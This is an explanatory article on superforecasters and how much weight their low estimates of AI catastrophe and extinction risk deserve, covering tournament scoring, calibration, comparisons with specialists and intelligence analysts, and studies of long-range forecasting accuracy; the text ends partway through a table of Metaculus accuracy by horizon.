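# Superforecasters and Extreme Risk: How Much Weight Their Track Record Deserves Against One's Own Estimate

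## What are superforecasters, and when does their view conflict with one's own?

Superforecasters are people who have ranked among the most accurate entrants in a forecasting tournament, where participants assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania brought the word into use in the 2010s. Most superforecasters are generalists, and they earned the title on questions, largely about politics and economics, that were mostly resolved within about a year. Researchers have since asked some of them about much larger and longer-term questions, including whether humanity will survive the century. Their probabilities for these risks have mostly been lower than those of specialists, meaning people who know the subject, whatever their forecasting record. The gap is widest for artificial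 intelligence. Anyone who has thought about AI and become seriously worried therefore has to decide how much, if at all, the superforecasters' record should change their own estimate.

### How a tournament picks them out

Most public predictions are too vague to score as right or wrong. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, and that a forecaster whose prediction seems to have failed can always claim that the event almost happened or is still coming. A tournament prevents these excuses. Each question names an event and a deadline, and entrants answer with a number, which they can change as news comes in. When the deadline passes, the question resolves, meaning that its outcome is settled and the organisers can score every forecast.

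The tournament that produced the first superforecasters ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, funded it, and five university teams competed to get the most accurate probabilities from a crowd. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, count more than 500 questions, on topics such as pandemics, changes of leadership and international negotiations. A typical question, from September 2011, was who would take office as president of Russia the following year. The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock and Mellers's own team, won using forecasts from thousands of volunteers.

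According to Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, the project ranked its forecasters on performance alone at the end of each season, which lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions, and selected the top 2%. It then put them into elite teams of twelve. Some of the experts whom Tetlock and colleagues consulted expected these forecasters to fall back towards the average the next year, as lucky winners do, but they kept their lead. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, now also recruits from its public forecasting site. There it considers accuracy along with "quality, and other factors", according to its *Who are the Superforecasters?*, so the word now covers a somewhat looser group than it once did.

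### Brier scores and calibration

The usual measure of performance is the Brier score. Take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average over all the questions. Lower is better and zero is perfect. Suppose that Ana and Ben forecast the same three events:

| Event | Outcome | Ana says | Ana's squared error | Ben says | Ben's squared error |
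|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A president wins re-election | Yes (1) | 80% | (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 | 95% | (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 |
| Two countries sign a ceasefire by June | No (0) | 30% | (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 | 5% | (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 |
| Oil passes $100 a barrel this year | No (0) | 10% | (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 | 70% | (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| **Brier score (average)** | | | **0.047** | | **0.165** |

Ben came closer than Ana on two of the three events, but his overall score was more than three times worse because squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Someone who said 50% each time would have scored 0.25. The rule also rewards honest forecasts. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* and announces *p*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so reporting any other number would worsen her expected score.

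Published Brier scores use two different scales, so scores from different papers may not be directly comparable. The table above uses a scale from 0 to 1. Mellers and colleagues use the example of a forecaster who gave Bashar al-Assad a 60% chance of still being Syria's president at the end of 2016. Assad was still president, so the forecast scores 0.16 on this scale. Some researchers add the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles the score. On that scale, which Atanasov and Himmelstein use, a 50% forecast scores 0.5 and the worst possible score is 2.

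Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. Three events are too few to check this for Ana or Ben; it takes dozens at each level of probability. Accuracy also depends on telling likelier events from less likely ones. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Her Brier score is 0.21, and a calibrated forecaster who can tell which days are more likely to be wet will get a better score.

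### Inside view and outside view

Two more terms come from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman traces them to a textbook on judgement and decision making that he and a team were writing for Israeli high schools in the 1970s. After about a year, he had everyone write down privately how long they thought the rest would take. The answers clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox realised that about 40% had never finished, and that the others he could recall had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The book took another eight years.

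The team's guess of two years was an inside view, based on its own plan, its progress and the chapters still to write. Fox's figures gave an outside view, an estimate based on how often similar things have happened. The set of similar cases is the reference class, and the frequency of an outcome within it is the base rate. Fox had known about the other teams all along, yet he had still written down a figure in line with everyone else's. Kahneman calls the outside view's near-perfect accuracy in this case a fluke. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class puts a forecaster in the right region, and that the forecaster can then adjust the estimate for the details of the case.

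For AI, much of the difficulty lies in choosing which cases count as similar, because different choices lead to very different estimates. A sceptic may count past technologies that people expected to change everything but that changed less. Vox reported that in a 2022 tournament on these risks, worried forecasters tended to start from the idea that a more intelligent species or civilisation overpowers its competitors.

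On internet forums about AI risk and deference, the meanings of "inside view" and "outside view" have drifted. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* traces "outside view" back to forecasting from a reference class and criticizes the term's spread well beyond that. Forum writers now often use "inside view" for whatever a person concludes before deferring to anyone, and "outside view" for what the person would conclude by trusting others. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay on how far to defer, pointed out that the two usages can conflict. Someone's private opinion may itself rest on a reference class, making it an outside view in Kahneman's sense and an inside view in the forum sense.

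From here on, an inside view is an estimate a person reaches by reasoning about the particulars of the case, before giving weight to what others think. An outside view is an estimate from base rates. Deference is moving towards someone's estimate because of who they are rather than because of their arguments. A superforecaster's probability is another person's judgement and may combine reasoning about particulars with base rates, so it is not automatically an outside view.

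### Catastrophe, extinction and other outcomes

Much apparent disagreement about AI risk comes from people giving probabilities for different events. In the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity, about 800 million people today, died within five years. Vox noted that the Second World War killed less than 4% of the world's population. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023) added in *The Extinction Tournament* that the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about 20%, but over decades, so perhaps no event in recorded history would qualify. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000.

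An event can easily be the former without coming close to the latter, and the forecasts reflect this. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, published the medians for AI. The Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) gives the figures for all causes together.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Specialists' median | Specialists ÷ superforecasters |
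|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

In this table, the specialists' estimate for AI catastrophe is about six times the superforecasters' (12% against 2.13%), and their estimate for AI extinction is about eight times as high (3% against 0.38%). Comparing one group's figure for catastrophe with the other's for extinction is misleading. It can make the gap look larger than a factor of 30 (12% against 0.38%) or make the groups seem nearly to agree (3% against 2.13%).

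Other well-known figures concern different outcomes. AI researchers surveyed in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave medians of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, for an outcome that included "permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity as well as extinction. That would include a future in which billions of people live on with no say over anything, which would count as neither catastrophe nor extinction in the tournament. The philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential by 2120. Hadshar warns that Ord's estimates are not directly comparable with the tournament's.

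Forecasts can also disagree more than their numbers suggest when they answer different questions. In September 2026 the columnist Tim Harford quoted Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who had put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Harford compared this with a new project involving Tetlock, in which AI forecasting systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%. The disagreement is larger than the roughly twofold gap between these figures. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it has also killed a billion people by 2050, so Hubinger's probability for the second event must be at least as high as the one he gave for the first, and is presumably higher.

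### An estimate of 20% and a median of 0.4%

A person who has worked through the arguments might put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 20%, then learn that the superforecasters' median is about 0.4%. Her estimate is about 50 times theirs. The superforecasters' figure comes from a 2022 tournament, whose results Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) later published in a journal as *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

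Before she treats this as a conflict, she should check what her 20% refers to. If she meant a catastrophe, the comparable figure is 2.13%, and the gap shrinks from fiftyfold to about ninefold. If she meant humans permanently losing control, the tournament has no matching figure. She should also ask whether she had already lowered her number in deference to people who are less worried, because moving further towards the superforecasters might then count the same opinions twice. If her 20% is her inside view of the same event by the same date, she and the superforecasters do disagree, and she has to decide whether their view should override hers.

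That could mean replacing her own estimate. She would drop the 20%, adopt 0.4% as her own belief, and assume her arguments went wrong somewhere, even if she can't find where. Most people do something like this when a doctor reads their scan.

It could also mean moving part of the way, depending on how much weight she gives each side. A simple average of the two estimates would be 10.2%, though other ways of averaging give much lower numbers. Alexander was in almost the same position in 2023. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, saw the tournament's 0.4%, and asked whether he was "forced to update". He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%, and reported that he could not make himself go lower.

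Or she could keep her own belief but act on the aggregate, the single figure computed from many people's forecasts. She would still say 20% when asked, but plan as if the answer were 0.4%. Alexander mentions this as a possible compromise. His reason for keeping the private number is that if people report only opinions they have already blended with everyone else's, whoever collects those opinions will count the same evidence repeatedly. A commenter on *Independent impressions*, a forum post about keeping the two kinds of belief apart, argues for the opposite arrangement, in which a person's considered belief takes account of other people's views but she chooses her research and career by her own impression. One ground is that if everyone in a community acts on the same blended belief, they may all work on the most likely scenario and neglect the others. Another is that she understands her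 own reasoning in detail, so she can better tell which actions would help if it is right. With the same two numbers, the two arrangements could lead someone to opposite decisions about whether to leave her job to work on AI safety.

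## How accurate are superforecasters on questions that resolve within a year or two?

The main reason to give the superforecasters' 0.4% more weight than anyone else's guess is their record. Most of what researchers know about that record comes from the IARPA tournament of 2011 to 2015, in which they did very well. The apparent size of their lead depends on the comparison, and nobody seems to have actually made the best-known one, which gives them a 30% advantage over professional intelligence analysts.

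### How the tournament worked

Each of the five teams recruited its own forecasters and built its own website, but all worked on the same questions, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021). *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two seasons, in which 199 questions closed. Most were yes-or-no questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, though one closed after 2 days and another after 418.

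Each question's score was averaged over the days it was open, so forecasters did better if they reached the right answer early and worse if they forgot to update an old forecast. The Good Judgment Project paid its volunteers a flat $150 for the first season and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy, and ranked the best of them on leaderboards. Every volunteer had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed about two hours of tests to get in, so even the "ordinary" forecasters were not representative of the public.

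The project beat the other four teams by between 35% and 72%, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at the company Good Judgment. IARPA stopped funding the other teams after the second season, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. The superforecasters were only part of the reason the project won. Its official forecasts came from a formula that combined many people's answers, gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then extremized the result (moved it closer to 0% or 100%). Mellers and colleagues report in a 2019 chapter that this formula beat a simple average of a control group's forecasts by as much as 60%.

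### The size of the lead

The first elite teams, 60 superforecasters in all, competed in the second season. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues compared them with other groups at different points while questions were open. The scores below are on the 0-to-2 scale, where answering 50% scores 0.5.

| Group in the second season | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
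| Trained, working alone | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Trained, in ordinary teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters, in elite teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week, the untrained volunteers were barely more accurate than chance. The superforecasters were already about as accurate as the untrained volunteers would be in the final week, so their skill improved their accuracy about as much as weeks or months of news improved the volunteers'.

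Tetlock has made larger claims of this kind, two of which Daniel Kokotajlo collected for AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. In his book, Tetlock wrote that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead, a ratio of three to one. In a later seminar, he said that superforecasters at 400 days did about as well as regular people at 80, a ratio of five to one, but Kokotajlo found the graph behind this claim hard to interpret. Superforecasters seem to have a head start of several months, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

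A simple rule is a harder benchmark than the untrained volunteers' forecasts. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) looked at forecasts made 30 days before the outcome was known. On the scale from 0 to 1, superforecasters scored 0.08, ordinary trained teams 0.14 and untrained volunteers 0.19. Only about a fifth of the questions ended in a change from the status quo. Anyone who had known that figure in advance and answered 20% every time would have scored 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. The untrained volunteers did worse than this, and the ordinary teams only slightly better. The superforecasters' score was half as large, which no rule that gives the same answer to every question could have achieved.

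Luck can't explain a lead like this. AI Impacts reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, whereas chance would have left about 2% of them at the top. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65. How much of the lead came from individual ability is less clear, because by the second season, when lucky winners would have fallen back, the top performers were working together, and the project had no similar group working alone. Some of them may well have done worse without their new teammates.

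### Where the advantage comes from

Training and teamwork both improved accuracy, and the evidence for this is good because the project randomly assigned ordinary volunteers to them. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Its effect lasted the whole season. Team members shared articles and argued about each other's reasons.

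The superforecasters also worked much harder. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams and 1.4 among people working alone, and they answered 95 questions on average, compared with 61 for members of ordinary teams. Frequent updating was the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy in the project, according to Mellers and colleagues. But updating can't explain all of the superforecasters' advantage. In the first week of a question, before there was much to update on, their score (lower is better) was already little more than half that of the untrained volunteers. By the last week it was about a quarter.

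Satopää and colleagues tried to separate the kinds of error that superforecasters avoid. They illustrate the idea with a researcher who tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows neither result should say 25%. One who learns the result of the first toss will say 0% or 50%, and this variation reflects information. One who wrongly thinks that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is bias. One who mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for the first will also say 0% or 50%, but this variation is noise because it has no relation to the outcome.

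The full model supposes that an event happens when a hidden quantity *Z*\*, which follows a normal distribution with variance 1, is above zero. Each forecaster has only her own reading of it, *Z*. Then:

- bias is the mean of *Z* minus the mean of *Z*\*;
- information is the covariance of *Z* and *Z*\*, from 0 (no information) to 1 (omniscience);
- noise is the variance of *Z* minus that covariance.

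Satopää and colleagues model a forecaster who doesn't know about her own bias and noise. She therefore reports the probability Φ(*Z*/√(1 − information)), where *Z* is her reading of the evidence and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They fitted the model to 140 yes-or-no questions that were open for no more than 180 days. A positive bias means that she expects too much change.

| Group | Bias | Information | Noise |
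|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.02 |
| Trained teams | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Superforecasters | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

The superforecasters did better on all three. The effect of changing one component depends on the other two, so the researchers calculated each component's contribution in all six possible orders and averaged the results. On average, about half of the superforecasters' improvement over untrained individuals came from less noise, a third from less bias and a sixth from more information. In earlier papers, researchers from the same project had praised superforecasters for picking up clues that others missed, but Satopää and colleagues now think that "discipline may matter more than creativity". They concede that some of what their model counts as noise could be systematic error that it fails to capture, though their tests on simulated data suggest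 this is unlikely to be the main explanation.

Superforecasters' biggest advantage is that their forecasts contain less noise, but averaging people's forecasts also removes noise. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging improves accuracy almost entirely in that way. The specialists' 3% for extinction from AI is a median, so much of their individual noise should already have cancelled out, and the superforecasters' advantage should count for less against it. One person's estimate of 20% hasn't been combined with anyone else's. She might have said 10% or 35% had she read different things that month, so where noise is concerned she has more to learn from the superforecasters' median than the specialists as a group do.

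In roughly the last ten days before a question resolved, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary teams, with average forecasts below the true frequency of change. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some of them were rounding small chances down to zero to climb the leaderboard. Rounding down usually improves a forecaster's score slightly, but it worsens the score a great deal in the rare cases when the event happens.

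### What rounding loses

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested the claim, made by many intelligence officials, that forecasters of world politics can't justify more precision than words such as "unlikely". They took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 of the project's volunteers, sorted them into a few categories, replaced each one with the midpoint of its category, and rescored them. With seven equal categories, for example, any forecast from 0% to 14% becomes 7%.

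Rounding forecasts into seven categories reduced superforecasters' accuracy the most. In Mellers and colleagues' version of the results, seven equal categories raised superforecasters' average Brier score by 10.4%, and the seven unequal ones that US intelligence agencies use raised it by 6.1%. The increases were 3.3% and 0.8% for trained teams, and about half a percent with either set for untrained individuals. So when a superforecaster says 63% rather than "likely", the extra detail usually carries some information, but it carries very little when an untrained volunteer does the same.

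It is less clear how finely superforecasters can distinguish between probabilities. In an earlier test by the project, rounding their answers to the nearest ten percentage points made the answers less accurate. AI Impacts at first reported this as the nearest five and later corrected it. On the scale with seven equal categories, 0.4% and 3% both become 7%, so the accuracy lost by rounding to that scale doesn't show that superforecasters can tell 0.4% from 3%.

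### Did they beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

In November 2013 the columnist David Ignatius wrote in the Washington Post that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. The claim has since become a standard argument for trusting superforecasters over experts, and is usually sourced to a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and colleagues. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin examined what that study had compared in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review for the research consultancy Arb.

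One study compared a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, where analysts traded on the outcomes of events and the price served as the forecast, with the Good Judgment Project's best formula, applied to its volunteers' survey answers. Over 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, the market scored 0.23 and the formula 0.15, which is 34.7% lower (lower scores are better). The volunteers included thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin first described the result as a win for superforecasters, but a commenter objected, and a representative of Good Judgment confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters.

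The formula for combining forecasts also produced much of the volunteers' lead over the analysts. The project's own prediction market, which used roughly the same kind of volunteers, was only about as accurate as the analysts' market, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably less accurate than the analysts. The volunteers led only when their forecasts were combined by the better method. Leech and Yagudin cautiously conclude that aggregation explains part of the gap, though these results would also fit with its explaining nearly all of it. Nobody has settled the question by applying the same formula to the analysts' own forecasts. Other explanations are also possible, such as analysts trusting secret information too much.

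Good Judgment can reasonably point to a prediction market that the project ran a year later for superforecasters only. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that it was statistically indistinguishable from the formula on the same questions. If the formula beat the analysts' market by a third in one year and the superforecasters' market matched the formula in the next, superforecasters would probably have beaten the analysts in a market too. This is suggestive, but the two comparisons come from different years and use different questions, and failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there was none.

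The analysts in the market were not necessarily specialists in the questions they bet on, so even a fair win over them would not have shown that forecasters beat specialists. As one commenter on the review pointed out, an analyst of the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble. Leech and Yagudin looked for better tests and found surprisingly few. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one test, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters won by about 3%. The reviewers were 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple models, but they were not similarly confident that they beat experts. They also suspected, with only 40% confidence, that technical knowledge helps more in a field like machine learning.

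### What the questions had in common

The best argument for trusting forecasting skill on new kinds of questions is that it applied widely within the tournament. The questions ranged from bond yields and the Syrian civil war to Arctic sea ice and Ebola. In data from the project's 2015 research, quoted by AI Impacts, people who were accurate on one region, question format or question length tended to be accurate on the others. A person with no special knowledge of Latin America could be good at forecasting events there.

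But the questions varied mostly in subject matter. They were always worded precisely, and their deadlines were usually only months away. Forecasters could often start from a base rate and revise their estimates as news came in. They saw their scores on dozens of questions a year, so those who were overconfident had many chances to notice and adjust.

A question about extinction by 2100 can be worded just as clearly, as it was in the 2022 tournament, but it has no agreed base rate, and nobody will score the answers in time for the forecasters to learn from them. Some of the superforecasters' habits should still help, especially their consistency. Their lack of bias is harder to carry over because it applied to how often governments fall or treaties get signed within a few months. A group can judge that well and still be badly wrong about how often a new technology escapes control.

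The number of questions also matters, as an example from the first season shows. Forecasters had to estimate the chance that a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as yes. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues report that the trained teams scored 1.44 on it, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. The trained teams' results on many other questions showed that they were the better forecasters.

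## How fast does accuracy fall over five, ten and twenty-five years?

The superforecasters built their record on questions that stayed open for about 100 days on average. In 2022, some of them answered a question about AI and extinction that stays open until 2100, nearly 300 times as long. Researchers can only test whether forecasting skill holds over such a long period by waiting, and hardly anyone began collecting suitable forecasts early enough. Tetlock began in the 1980s, and his data are still the closest thing to a direct test.

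### Expert Political Judgment

Long before the IARPA tournament, Tetlock asked political specialists for probabilities and checked them against what happened. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. Luke Muehlhauser describes the design in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, which has helped to fund Tetlock's work. Each participant made forecasts about four countries, two inside their own field and two outside it, on about seventeen topics such as economic growth, defence spending and which party would hold power. Most questions offered three outcomes. Growth, for example, could speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Tetlock could therefore calculate how well random guessing would do. He also compared the forecasts with simple rules, such as extrapolating from base rates.

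The specialists had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and the economy, and trouble outperforming participants from other fields on questions in their own. Some reviewers went further and treated the book as proof that experts predict no better than a chimp throwing darts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, reject that summary. They also deny that the book showed forecasting to be futile beyond three or five years, because the book had no data on forecasts that long.

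That second denial is a little surprising, since Tetlock wrote in 2015 that accuracy in the project had "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser went back to the figures. The questions had horizons of up to 25 years, but by 2005 only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due and none of the 25-year ones, so "long-term" in the book mostly means three to five years. Accuracy did move towards chance over that longer horizon, but it started low and didn't fall far. On Tetlock's scale, the specialists' forecasts captured about 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead and about 13% over the longer horizon, while the average gap between their probabilities and the true frequencies grew from about 15 percentage points to 16.

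### Nuclear weapons and borders, 1988 to 2022

As a sideline, Tetlock put some longer-range questions to 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The last of the 25-year forecasts reached their end date in 2022, and the 2024 paper reports the scores.

In both years he asked how likely each of 21 candidates (20 countries and "any terrorist group") was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he added 40 questions about whether a region would break away from a country or a border between two countries would move. He chose slow-moving subjects because questions nobody can answer, such as who will be the American president in 25 years, would have favoured the sceptics. He also left out countries like Iceland, because such easy questions would have inflated the forecasters' accuracy.

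Five of the 42 nuclear questions ended in a change, because India, Pakistan and North Korea went on to declare themselves nuclear powers. Pakistan and North Korea were on the list in both years, so each counts twice, while India was on it only in 1988. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change, including the break-up of Sudan and Russia's seizure of Ukrainian territory.

In the paper, forecasters count as specialists if they had made the subject a good part of their career (the 1988 test) or had written about it (the 1997 test). There were four specialists on nuclear weapons in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and there were nine on borders. The others were highly educated generalists. The table gives Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better. The "base-rate rule" assigns every question a probability equal to the true frequency of change for its horizon, which nobody could have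 known at the time.

| Subject and horizon | Questions that ended in change | Base-rate rule | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
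| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists were clearly more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. When specialists gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. Specialists also exaggerated the danger less than generalists did, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected them to exaggerate a danger that their careers depend on. People who study AI risk for a living face the same suspicion. Specialist knowledge made no measurable difference to accuracy on questions about borders.

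Accuracy also fell faster on borders. Between 5 and 25 years the base-rate rule's score worsened by 0.08 on both subjects, so the questions became harder by about the same amount. The specialists' score on nuclear weapons worsened by only 0.03 and the generalists' by 0.05, while on borders both groups' scores worsened by 0.09. After 25 years the nuclear specialists still had half the rule's error. The border forecasters began with about a third less error than the rule and finished with about an eighth less. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas political science has few firm principles about when borders move. That may be right, but with only two subjects to compare, almost any difference between them could be the cause.

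They also projected the scores beyond 25 years. For this they fitted the curve

Brier score at *t* years = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*α*)^(−*β*)),

which starts at 0 and climbs towards 1, with *α* and *β* setting how quickly. On this curve the nuclear specialists would still beat someone who answers 50% to everything after a hundred years, and the border forecasters would draw level with that person just after fifty. Answering 50% is a feeble strategy here, though. Anyone who always predicts "no change" beats it for as long as fewer than a quarter of the questions end in change. And three horizons are not much to fit a century-long curve to.

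### How people stretch a short-range estimate

The forecasters had to give cumulative probabilities, which can only rise as the horizon lengthens. If an event has the same probability *f* in every period, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 1% yearly risk of nuclear war becomes 63.4% over a century. A 10% risk over five years becomes about 41% over twenty-five.

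Most people who started at 10% or more for the first five years didn't raise their later answers as far as a constant yearly risk would require. They seem to have stayed close to their first number, although they may have expected the risk to fade. The nuclear specialists came closest to the constant-risk formula. If superforecasters also stay too close to their first number, their estimates for 2100 will be too low, but nobody tested them here. A constant yearly risk is also a poor model of AI, since the technology changes from year to year.

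In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance within 10 years and 11% within 25, while generalists gave 13% and 18%. No one used one, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the generalists 0.73, where lower is better. We can't tell from one run of history whether the specialists judged the risk well or were lucky. Both groups gave about 30% for 50 years and about 40% for 100, so knowing which group was more accurate up to 2022 doesn't help in choosing between their estimates for the century.

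### How much the study can bear

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in multiples of 10% and were told to round anything closer to 0% than to 10% down to zero, so 0.4% and 3% again come out the same. Zeros made up 65% of all answers. The specialists' lead over the generalists on nuclear weapons is highly statistically significant (*p* < 0.001), but all the changes came from three countries, and forecasts about the same country over 5, 10 and 25 years are hardly independent. The lead remained when the researchers looked only at the countries that did go nuclear, so it didn't come only from giving low probabilities to countries such as Sweden and Brazil.

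None of these forecasters were superforecasters. Nobody had selected them for accuracy, and the tournament that produced the first superforecasters was still more than a decade away. At 25 years, the study finds an advantage only for people who knew the subject. This is some evidence that long-range forecasting is possible, but not that a generalist with an excellent short-range record would beat a specialist at it.

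Averaging several people's forecasts helped most at 25 years, and the average beat a larger share of the individual forecasters as the horizon grew. A more elaborate formula, designed to combine different people's information, did best at 5 and 10 years but slightly worse than plain averaging at 25. Tetlock and colleagues take this to mean that people disagree about the distant future largely because of noise. If so, whoever the better forecasters are, the person with the 20% estimate has even more reason to consider other people's estimates on a question about 2100 than on one about next year.

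### Why older predictions are little help

Muehlhauser looked for studies that had checked large numbers of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found a few and concluded that it was hard to learn much from any of them. There should be a large record of long-range forecasts, since people were publishing predictions about the year 2000 at least as early as the 1960s.

Many of the forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. Others are clear, such as a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000. But forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. There is usually no simple rule to compare the forecasts with either, so a reader can't tell whether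 a correct one was difficult. The people who commissioned even the most prominent exercises also seem never to have checked the results, which probably did little to motivate the forecasters.

Muehlhauser then paid for a new study of more than 400 old forecasts, but it was also flawed. Its researchers treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, someone predicted in 1978 that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, and Muehlhauser considers the forecast nearly right. The researchers marked it as a failure because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. Muehlhauser advises against drawing any major conclusion from the study's results.

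Statistical models have a better record where long data series exist. Lunsford and West (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found that simple models of economic variables were reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years. At those horizons, a well-calibrated forecast can be a very wide range that correctly reflects the uncertainty. Calibration also depends on past values of the variable being forecast, which don't exist for human extinction.

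### Accuracy by horizon on forecasting websites

Forecasting websites have many more questions, though few of them run for long. Metaculus, where anyone can make forecasts, publishes two combined predictions for each question. The community prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The other, which the site calls the Metaculus prediction, gives more weight to forecasters with good records. Vasco Grilo, who analysed the site's data in *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* (2023), listed the average Brier scores at several distances from the outcome:

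| Time before the outcome | Questions | Community prediction | Metaculus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,710 | 0.092 | 0.087 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 0.106 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 | 0.109 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 | 0.111 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 | 0.104 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 | 0.182 |

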